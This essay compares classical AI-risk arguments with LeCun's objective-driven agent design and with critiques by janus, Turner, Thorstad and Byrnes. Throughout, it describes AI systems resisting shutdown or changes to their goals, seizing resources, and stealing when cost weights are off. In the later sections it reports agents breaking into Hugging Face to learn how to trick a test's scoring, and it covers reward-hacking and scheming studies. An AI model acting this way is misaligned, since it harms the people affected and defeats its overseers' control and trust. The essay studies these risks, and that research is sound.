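# Does the classical theory of utility-maximizing AI apply to agents that plan with a world model and a cost function?

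## The classical theory and the design of objective-driven agents

Research on AI risk studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how their designers could prevent it. Between about 2008 and 2016, much of this research concerned planners that maximize an objective someone has specified. The arguments about these planners make up the *classical theory*. According to this theory, such a planner, given almost any objective, would have reason to gather resources, resist being switched off, and meet its objective in ways nobody intended.

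Most of the AI systems that later came into general use were large language models, which learn to predict text, and critics replied that these look nothing like the utility maximizer in the classical arguments. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, promotes a rival design that is much more like a utility maximizer. An *objective-driven agent* chooses actions by searching for those whose predicted results have the lowest cost. Whether the classical arguments apply to such an agent depends on what they assume and what the design contains.

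### Expected utility

The classical theory takes its account of choice from economics. A utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over all outcomes s

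Here P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a. The rule is to take the action with the highest EU. Suppose a chess-playing robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It can play a beginner and win six games for certain, or enter a tournament that offers a 40% chance of 20 wins and a 60% chance of none. Playing the beginner has an EU of 6. Entering the tournament has an EU of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8, so the robot enters the tournament. The electricity bill and the beginner's disappointment do not appear in U, so they do not affect the choice.

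The chess robot comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system would turn itself into a utility maximizer, even if engineers did not build it as one on purpose. A system that can modify itself has reason to work out what its goals are, write them down as a utility function, and remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. In support, he cited a *coherence theorem*, a result under which choices that meet certain conditions amount to maximizing expected utility.

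### Instrumental convergence, corrigibility and edge instantiation

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same means, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals, are useful for many different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called the resulting tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it in general form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level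 of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will drop a foolish objective.

Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, but estimates a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off before it plays them. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected 0.8 × 100 = 80 wins. Disabling the switch takes the time of five games and leaves 95 wins, so the robot disables it, even though its utility function contains no term for survival. If disabling the switch took the time of 25 games, the robot would do better to leave it alone, because the time lost would outweigh the incentive to prevent shutdown.

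Bostrom himself attached such conditions. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. He allowed that gathering and using resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do so easily. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good instrumental reasons to act without one, as people do when they file tax returns.

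*Corrigibility* is the property of not resisting shutdown or changes to one's objective. An expected utility maximizer lacks it even in ordinary cases. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. A maximizer also has an incentive to resist changes to its objective. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), someone tries to alter the chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. The robot resists because it judges the change by its current utility function, under which it might win 50 games of chess instead of 100 and gain nothing from checkers. Bostrom thought this incentive was in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another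 with the same goals continues. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the shutdown argument using chess. Omohundro said his nine-year-old nephew could explain the sentence to his friends, and complained that very smart people kept disputing the argument.

*Edge instantiation* is the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy an objective through an extreme case its designer did not intend. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if there are 32 paperclips that meet the specification, and 0 otherwise. After making them, the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. One more inspection would make it 99.99% sure, which adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. If no other action adds more and inspecting uses up nothing the agent values, even this small gain is enough to make it keep inspecting and gather resources for further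 inspections. The designer picked a small number to keep the project small, but put nothing in the objective that would make the agent stop. In a cruder case from Omohundro's talk, the chess robot's utility is the value of an internal register that counts its wins, so its best plan is to increase the register without playing chess. His remedy was to define utility by what happens in the world instead of by the register.

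The classical argument rests on three assumptions. First, the machine has an explicit objective that ranks outcomes, and it uses this objective to judge every plan, including plans that affect the machine itself. Second, its model of the world is good enough to include the off switch, the operator and the effect of tampering with either. Third, its search is strong enough to find plans that involve such tampering. A chess program that considers only legal chess moves will never find one. Omohundro said that he did not care whether a system was built from neural nets or theorem provers, because self-improvement would lead all of them to pursue an explicit objective. The argument does not need that step for an objective-driven agent, because the designers give it an objective at the start.

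### The components of LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that he presented as a vision and not as a technical result. He began from the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need enormous numbers of examples or trials and still drive less reliably. His explanation is that people and animals have internal models of how the world works, which let them predict the result of an action without trying it. In a Harvard lecture titled *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the agent's costs into a task objective, which measures the distance from a goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to keep the agent safe.

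The architecture has six modules. *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. The *world model*, which is learned, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It also fills in what the sensors missed.

The *cost module* gives each predicted state a number, which the agent tries to keep low. LeCun calls this number energy, or discomfort, and it has two parts. The designers hard-wire the first part, the intrinsic cost. The second part, the *critic*, is a learned estimate of the cost that will arise beyond the planning horizon, the last step for which the agent makes predictions. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

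C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic. LeCun's suggested intrinsic terms for a robot include penalties for excessive force on its limbs, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. He also mentions curiosity, the company of humans, and a reward for actions with an observable impact. With the first three terms, a designer would directly install a fair part of self-preservation as an end, whereas the classical theory derives the self-preservation on Bostrom's list as a means to other ends.

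LeCun also wants the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the agent's behavior does not drift in a bad direction. In this design, the engineers protect the objective from change, at least at first, whereas the classical theory predicts that the machine will do so itself.

The *actor* proposes actions. It contains the *planner*, which searches for a low-cost sequence of actions. The *short-term memory* stores states with their times and intrinsic costs. From these records, the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that follows a given state some time later.

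The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand, partly by setting the weights u and v so that the agent can focus on one subgoal and then another. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. He warns that if the configurator could adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, the agent's basic drives, including the terms that act as guardrails, might become hard to control.

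### Prediction in latent space

The world model makes its predictions in a *latent space*, a compressed internal representation, rather than predicting the next camera image, because most of what a camera records is unpredictable and does not matter. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree or every ripple on a pond will move, and a driver does not need it to. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun compares this approach to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules.

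His method for learning such a representation is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Take two pieces of data, x and y, for instance a few seconds of video and the few seconds after them. One encoder (a network that compresses its input) turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then tries to produce s_y from s_x, with the help of a variable z that stands for whatever x does not reveal. Training lowers the prediction error

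D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between the actual and the predicted representation. In LeCun's example, x shows a car approaching a fork in the road. The encoders keep its position, direction and speed and drop the trees along the road, while z records whether the car goes left or right.

If both encoders produce the same constant for every input, the prediction is always perfect but the representation is useless. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training also maximizes the information each representation carries about its input and minimizes the information in z. If z carried too much information, the predictor could get the answer from z without using the past. When the agent plans with a JEPA, the predictor receives a proposed action along with the present state.

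Engineers could also stack several JEPAs, with the higher ones making coarser predictions over longer times. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrates this with a cook making crêpes. The upper level predicts that the cook will mix the ingredients and ladle batter into a pan, while the bottom level predicts the path of the cook's hands, millisecond by millisecond, and only for a short time ahead. Planning at the upper level sets subgoals for the lower one. In the Harvard lecture, the top-level cost is the distance to Paris, from which the planner derives the subgoal of reaching the airport, and from that, finding a taxi. This design therefore routinely produces instrumental goals. The classical claim that very different tasks would lead to the same instrumental goals is stronger.

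When an agent predicts in latent space, its cost module receives only the latent state, so a detail that the encoder dropped cannot raise the cost. If a household robot's encoder ignores scratches on the table, scratches do not raise its cost. LeCun suggests, as a partial remedy, training the representation to predict some variables that the designers already know to be relevant, but this helps only with variables that someone thought of. Omohundro's advice to define utility by events in the world is therefore hard to follow literally here, since the agent scores its own representation of those events.

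### One planning cycle

*Receding-horizon planning* means planning a fixed number of steps ahead, carrying out the first step or steps, and then planning again. Control engineers call it model predictive control, and LeCun traces the use of predictive models in their field to the 1950s. His design differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

Consider a robot arm that has to move a full cup to a coaster 50 centimeters away. First, perception encodes the camera image as a latent state s[0], which captures the position of the cup and the pose of the arm. The actor then proposes several sequences of H actions, where H is the planning horizon. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first action, feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and continues until it reaches s[H]. The cost module scores the predicted states. Written out,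 the planner looks for the actions that minimize

J(a[0], …, a[H−1]) = c(s[1]) + c(s[2]) + … + c(s[H]) + V(s[H])

with s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). Here c is the intrinsic cost of a state and V is the critic's estimate of all the cost that comes after step H. (LeCun's own formula adds the critic's term at every step. The version with a single estimate at the end makes the division of labor easier to see.)

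Now let H be 3. Let the cost of a state be the cup's distance from the coaster in units of ten centimeters, plus 5 if the cup tilts far enough to spill. The arm has three candidate sequences:

| Sequence | Distances | Spill penalty | Cost over 3 steps | Critic's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swing | 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Steady lift | 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Path behind a lamp | 4, 3, 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

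The path behind the lamp has the lowest predicted cost over three steps, but it leaves the arm wedged. The critic, trained on earlier episodes, estimates a high cost for getting out of such states. With that estimate included, the steady lift has the lowest total cost, so the agent chooses it. The arm carries out only the first motion of the lift. The next camera image shows the cup 4.5 units from the coaster instead of the 4 the world model predicted, perhaps because the cup was heavier than usual. The agent stores the new state and its cost in memory, discards the rest of the plan and plans again from the new position.

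A real planner would consider far more than three sequences. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each motor command would change the total cost. It can then adjust all the commands to lower the cost, and repeat this until the cost stops falling. When the choices are discrete, such as left or right at a fork, he suggests tree search or other methods that do not need gradients. When the future is uncertain, the planner can run the world model several times with different values of z and minimize either the average cost or the highest cost.

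In the averaging version, minimizing average cost is the same as maximizing expected utility if utility is the negative of J and the probabilities are those the world model gives to the values of z. The agent chooses a sequence of actions instead of a single action. Planning for the worst case follows a different rule.

Full planning is slow, and LeCun's agent has a single world model that can serve only one task at a time. He therefore adds an *amortized actor*, a network trained to output good actions directly so that the agent need not search each time. The planner first finds good action sequences, and the network then learns to reproduce them from the state alone. After enough practice, the arm could move cups without using the world model or the cost module. It could also start a shorter search from the network's output.

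A language model's objectives shape the network during training, whereas an objective-driven agent computes its cost afresh for each plan it considers. In training, the network reads a large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. In a later stage, people or automatic checks rate its outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. To produce text, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. LeCun stresses in LeCun and Manyika that a pure language model performs no search as it writes. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he regards as a very primitive form of search.

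### The two side by side

| Assumption of the classical theory | Counterpart in LeCun's design | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | Cost module | By design for the intrinsic cost; open for the learned critic |
| Model of the world | World model in latent space | By design; open whether it covers the agent's own shutdown |
| Search over plans | Planner | By design, except when the amortized actor acts alone |
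| Search strong enough to find unintended plans | Method left unspecified | Open |
| Goal that extends into the future | H steps plus the critic | Open |

The design includes an objective, a world model and a search, but doesn't specify how strong the search is. LeCun himself warned that finding good action sequences may be very difficult in practice, especially where a small change in an action changes the cost abruptly.

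A planner can avoid shutdown only if its world model can predict shutdown. LeCun proposes that the agent have a separate model of itself, but he describes this as a model of how its commands move its body, which is much narrower than a model that predicts an operator reaching for a switch. If the agent did have such a model, its behavior would depend on how the designers wrote the cost. If the cost is the cup's distance from the coaster, switching off the arm leaves the cup where it is and every later state has a high cost, so the agent has the same reason to avoid shutdown as the chess robot. If the cost counts only motor force and energy use, being switched off has the lowest cost of any available future.

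It is harder to judge how far into the future the agent's objectives extend. A planner with a horizon of a few seconds does not predict a shutdown planned for this evening. The agent could take that shutdown into account only through the critic, which learns from costs stored in memory, and the agent records no costs while it is off. However, LeCun allows the memory to hold states that the world model has only imagined, so the critic could in principle learn about situations that the agent has never experienced.

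The critic raises a further difficulty, which the classical theory mostly passed over by taking the machine's objective as given. Perception, the world model, the critic and the amortized actor are all trained, and training can produce *inner misalignment*, in which a trained component pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. The planner minimizes a total that includes both the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate. An engineer can read the intrinsic cost, but for the critic's estimate has only a network's weights to inspect.

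## The case that the classical theory misdescribes AI, and how far it rests on language models

From 2022 on, several researchers argued that the classical theory describes the wrong kind of machine. They were considering language models and networks trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high numerical score, called reward. Neither kind of system needs to contain an objective that it uses to compare plans. LeCun's design does contain one, so criticisms of the theory based on language models may not apply to objective-driven agents.

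### A predictor of text has no single goal

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the older discussion of AI as a debate over three designs. An agent pursues a goal without further human intervention, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that language models such as GPT-3 are none of these.

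The argument starts from the fact that people with very different aims wrote the training text. Much of it, such as the date on a web page, expresses no aim at all. A good predictor has to be able to continue all of it, so it can write the next line for a character who wants to rob a train as readily as for the sheriff. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared them to the laws of physics and the things that obey those laws. In this comparison, a character's aims are not the network's aims, just as an animal's desire for food is not a property of the laws of physics.

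If we treat the network as an agent whose goal is to predict text accurately, the classical theory would lead us to expect it to try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid shutdown. Janus saw no reason to expect any of this. The text the network trains on already exists, and its predictions cannot change that text, so training cannot favor predictions for their consequences.

This applies almost only to pure prediction. Janus accepted that a simulated character could plan and do harm, and still found the theoretical case that goal-directed agents are dangerous compelling. On janus's account, instrumental convergence arises when a system selects actions for their consequences, which is a fair description of a planner. The essay's picture roughly fits an objective-driven agent's world model, which also learns by predicting, but it doesn't fit the planner, which uses those predictions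 to compare action sequences by cost.

### Reward as a training signal

Reinforcement learning looks closer to the classical theory, because textbooks describe the agent as maximizing reward. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, came to think this description was mistaken. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognizing trash and steering toward the can.

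The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. That doesn't mean it will try to get the button pressed, because training has strengthened computations about trash and none about the button. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward over a finished task when it could have only one of them. He thought deep reinforcement learning would probably not produce systems that care mainly about reward. He points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

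Part of this case depends on the classical theory. A robot that cares about putting trash away would foresee that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button, so that less trash would end up in the can. It would leave the button alone to protect its goal, and goal protection is one of the convergent means on Bostrom's list. In a footnote, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope's remark that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. So the essay undermines the assumption that we can infer a machine's aim from the reward its designers chose, but it doesn't undermine instrumental convergence for whatever aim the machine does have.

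In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust how a network tends to act but don't make it plan with a model of the world. He also granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by weighing every computable model of its surroundings, is explicitly a reward maximizer. He thought this didn't matter in practice, because he knew of no real system that becomes more like AIXI as reinforcement learning improves it.

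An objective-driven agent's planner is explicitly designed to minimize the cost, so there is no need to ask whether it learned that goal in training. The question still applies to the amortized actor, which, like the trash robot, may have learned only habits and not the goal.

Turner had made a different complaint on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He called objective maximization an improper frame for getting the properties we want from a very powerful AI, and described a system that surveys the outcomes it could bring about and uses a rule to find the best one. This is an argument against building such a system, and it counts against LeCun's proposal at least as much as against the classical theorists.

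### Counting possible goals

Some arguments for AI risk are based on counting the goals a capable system could have while still behaving well in training. The reasoning is that there are a huge number of these goals and the designers intended only a few, so training will probably produce one of the others. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has discussed a version about schemers, systems that behave well in training to gain power later.

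Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. By the same reasoning, a network will probably fail on new data, because a huge number of functions fit its training data and almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Among the functions that get all 992 right, the share that also gets most of the rest right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, but in practice networks do generalize to new problems.

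Training can also reach the bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a solution near them that scored 98.5%. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible outcomes until we know how training selects among them.

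Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and others replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions, since more settings of a network's parameters produce them. This weighted count predicts that networks will generalize. Some of those who replied believe that most of the weight still falls on goals that people would not want. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on the weighting, which nobody in the exchange derives.

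Much of this dispute does not apply to an objective-driven agent, because its designers choose the intrinsic cost instead of having training select it from a large pool of candidates. Training does produce the critic, however, so both the counting argument and the parody apply to it.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would give a network a separate "goal slot" whose contents someone could swap. They argue that such a network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task, and that a network trained as a whole usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts. LeCun's cost module is a goal slot that engineers put in on purpose. If Belrose and Pope are right, his agents may perform worse than less modular ones on any particular task. That would be a commercial problem for the design, but it would not make the agents any safer.

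One of Belrose and Pope's examples resembles a planner. A hospital system asks a language model for N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that an enormous N would yield plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate. They accept edge instantiation but reject power-seeking, because they argue that even an enormous N would not yield a plan to blackmail the hospital into canceling all surgery.

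In the hospital argument, the classifier would not rate blackmail as safe because it learned from past medical plans, and blackmail lacks the features that marked those plans as safe. An objective-driven agent scores the predicted state of the world rather than the plan's resemblance to past plans. If its world model predicts that blackmail would end all surgery, and with it all malpractice suits, the resulting state has a low cost however strange the plan looks. The hospital argument applies to such an agent only where its world model or a learned cost function is unreliable for unfamiliar plans. This unreliability may be common, and it would make the agent's behavior erratic in other ways.

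### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad sets aside the question of whether AI systems really have and optimize goals, so his argument does not depend on the absence of an objective. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
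2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization in his statement of instrumental convergence and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that an agent has several goals at once, so what serves one goal may be unacceptable in light of the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

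The same mixture of motives is why Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Pursuit. Thorstad wants his salary each month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue great power at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks to control all of humanity. The low odds of success partly explain this, but he thinks most people also find world domination unappealing.

A defender of the classical theory can reply that a misaligned AI would lack these other motives. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that either gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting", or values something else so highly that the gains it could achieve outweigh the disempowerment, which he calls "rapid swamping".

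He doubts that the familiar laboratory failures are evidence of either. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were very simple systems. (He also rejects the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, on separate grounds.)

Thorstad grants that "it is easy to see why rewards could be dramatically mis-specified" if designers had to formalize them and hard-code them into agents. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals this way, since language models already show considerable moral understanding.

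To illustrate, Thorstad gave GPT-4o a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no and gave the right moral reasons. But one conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a target to meet. Thorstad himself writes that assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major role in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed.

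### What survives when designers write down the cost

LeCun's intrinsic cost fits the condition in that concession almost word for word, because engineers formalize it and hard-wire it. The agent could contain a component that understands English and ethics well, and the planner would still choose the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. For that understanding to affect the choice, the designers would have to make it part of the cost, for instance with a learned term that estimates how strongly people would object to each predicted state. The term would then have to stay accurate while the planner searches for states that get a low estimate, which is harder than answering a question in a chat.

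Mixed motives fare better, because the cost is already a weighted sum of terms. Take an objective-driven agent that raises money for a charity, with the cost

C = S + w × K

where S is the shortfall from the target in thousands of dollars, K is the number of thefts the world model predicts, and w is the weight on each theft. Legal fundraising would bring in $6,000. A single theft would cover the whole target.

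| Target | w | Cost of legal plan | Cost of theft | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Theft |
| $10,000 | 50 | 4 | 50 | Legal plan |
| $1,000,000 | 50 | 994 | 50 | Theft |

With a weight of 3, the agent steals because the designers penalized theft too lightly, which is underweighting. With a weight of 50, it doesn't steal, like Thorstad outside the bank. If someone then raises the target to a million dollars without changing the weight, the agent steals again, which is swamping. By contrast, Thorstad says he would not toss his scruples dramatically aside even for great instrumental gain. A designer can imitate that firmness by capping S or by ruling out every plan with K above zero.

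Both repairs fail if the latent space represents stolen and donated dollars the same way, because K is then zero for every plan. A person can see that a new kind of swindle is unfair, but a written cost penalizes only what its terms cover. The planner may find a way of getting money, or influence over people with money, that nobody thought to list.

Extra cost terms can also push an agent toward seeking power. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. LeCun's suggested penalty for low energy reserves is an example. A robot with that term might guard its charger even when no task required it.

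So for an objective-driven agent, the inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit depends on the other terms in the cost function and their weights. It can easily hold if the designers are careless. The inference to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit still needs a separate argument. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead and is penalized for the force it uses would have little reason to take over a government. Someone who thinks a more ambitious version would seek catastrophic power has to specify the cost function, planning horizon and strength of search that would lead it to do so. Thorstad's demand for that argument is as reasonable here as it was for language models. The only part of his case that doesn't carry over is the reassurance that the system would understand what we meant and act on it.

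### Misconduct without a cost module

That reassurance looks weaker for language models too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents joined the attack although they recognized it as unethical and outside their task. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behavior. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

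These agents were language models with further training and no engineered cost module, yet they sought access and information as means to a passing score. Janus's argument does not cover them, because it concerns networks that learn only to predict. Turner's argument may cover them, since training could have strengthened a habit of getting tasks marked as solved without making reward itself the aim. The agents could tell that the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway. This counts against Thorstad, who offered his exchange with GPT-4o as evidence that such behavior was unlikely. It does not undermine his distinction between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents were trying to pass a test and disempowering humanity would not have helped.

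It is unclear how much one incident can show. A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) had compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would act as an interpreter in the jungle, but when he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

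Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found similar faults in the scheming literature: anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and words such as "pretending" that assume a mind. In one study of AI systems playing chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as hacking the game, though these might just have been bad moves. In other studies, researchers gave a model a goal to achieve no matter what, told it to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers there too, the shutdown result may show only that models waver between conflicting instructions. They say they want stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

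The warning about anecdotes applies equally to Thorstad's chat with GPT-4o. It doesn't apply to the Hugging Face investigation, which drew on more than a thousand transcripts and concerned a break-in that really happened. But the reasoning the agents wrote down may not be what produced their actions, and the investigation had no control condition, so we don't know whether the same agents would have attacked if the test had been easier or if their training had rewarded passing scores less. With an objective-driven agent, engineers could run part of the missing comparison directly by changing one term of the intrinsic cost at a time and checking whether the misconduct stops.

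## The case that objective-driven agents bring the old dangers back

Being able to edit the intrinsic cost term by term helps only if someone knows what to write in it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks nobody does. This is the central argument of his *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the most detailed critique of the design.

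Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, but he objects to the few sentences in which LeCun suggests terms for the intrinsic cost. LeCun presents the architecture as a path to machines that people can control and that feel something like empathy. Byrnes replies that the architecture may lead to such machines, but only if someone first writes an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect good behavior from an agent able to do scientific research.

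### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Some of LeCun's suggested cost terms correspond to hunger, pain and curiosity, and each makes control over humans useful to the agent. Suppose a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down. If its world model predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or, better, to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. Pain and curiosity terms create similar incentives, since people might hurt the robot, fail to protect it, or not give it enough new things to do.

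Byrnes argues that deleting the three terms could stop the agent from working, because LeCun included curiosity so that the world model would learn from varied situations. More importantly, the terms that people want have the same effect. Suppose the cost falls when the agent designs a better solar cell. The agent then has a reason to acquire money, computers and laboratory time, and to avoid a shutdown, which would end the project. The designers can't delete that term, because they built the agent to design better solar cells.

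Another reply is that perhaps we should just treat the machines well, since people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are good colleagues. Byrnes points out that people also have drives toward friendship, kindness and following norms. Sociopaths also get hungry and bored, but treating them kindly does not make them kind, though they may cooperate for as long as it benefits them. So the agent needs a cost term that makes human welfare an end in itself, and even then the other terms may outweigh it, as selfish motives sometimes outweigh kindness in people.

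### The prosociality classifier

LeCun does suggest social terms for the cost function. The cost would be low when the agent interacts with people, receives their praise or sees joyful people nearby, and high when people are in pain. Byrnes found this too vague to program, so he guessed at an implementation and invited LeCun to correct him.

First, a robot flails around more or less at random while its camera and microphone record. Paid workers then rate frames of the video from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A weighted average combines the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. A neural network learns to predict this average from any frame. Engineers then freeze the network, which means that they stop training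 it, and put it in the cost module:

IC(s) = (hunger, pain and curiosity terms) − w × P(s)

Here P(s) is the predicted prosociality score and w is its weight.

Suppose the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. In their delirium, they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drips on. The agent has company, conversation, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so P could be close to its maximum.

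Byrnes offers this as one of nearly endless edge cases and doesn't predict this one in particular. An agent might never try to bring it about, for much the same reason that Byrnes isn't trying to get heroin. A better set of questions would also rule it out. One reader suggested scoring how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and nobody was manipulating them. Byrnes agreed that it was easy to make LeCun's proposal less bad, but he knew of no version that gave strong reason for trust.

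He saw two deeper problems in how learned components handle unfamiliar input. One is that the classifier learned from footage of a clumsy robot but has to score whatever the agent sees later. In his example, the agent finds that movies of happy people raise P, even though no people are present. It starts making its own movies and, while adjusting the settings, discovers a texture that raises P far more than any real person does. It then plays the clip on a loop, which seems harmless unless somebody wants to turn it off.

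The other problem is that the critic was trained on the costs of past situations but has to evaluate plans unlike anything the agent has tried. An agent that can invent new technology can consider plans that would change the world more than anything in history, and the critic's training data included no outcomes of such plans.

Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, with the agent itself as the adversary. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, and an estimate can be very low because it is wrong. Suppose a critic assigns an absurdly low cost to one terrible plan in every 10,000 and estimates the rest correctly. An agent that compares ten plans will encounter such an error in about one decision in 1,000. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will typically find about ten, and it will pick one of them because nothing else scores as well. Better search therefore makes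 the agent behave worse even though the critic is the same.

Errors in the frozen classifier are permanent, but the critic keeps learning. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that after an agent carries out a bad plan, the actual cost corrects the critic. He thinks the critic's errors matter in two situations. The agent might do something irreversible, such as rewriting its own cost function, or it might deliberately avoid an experience that would change what it wants, like a person who refuses an addictive drug.

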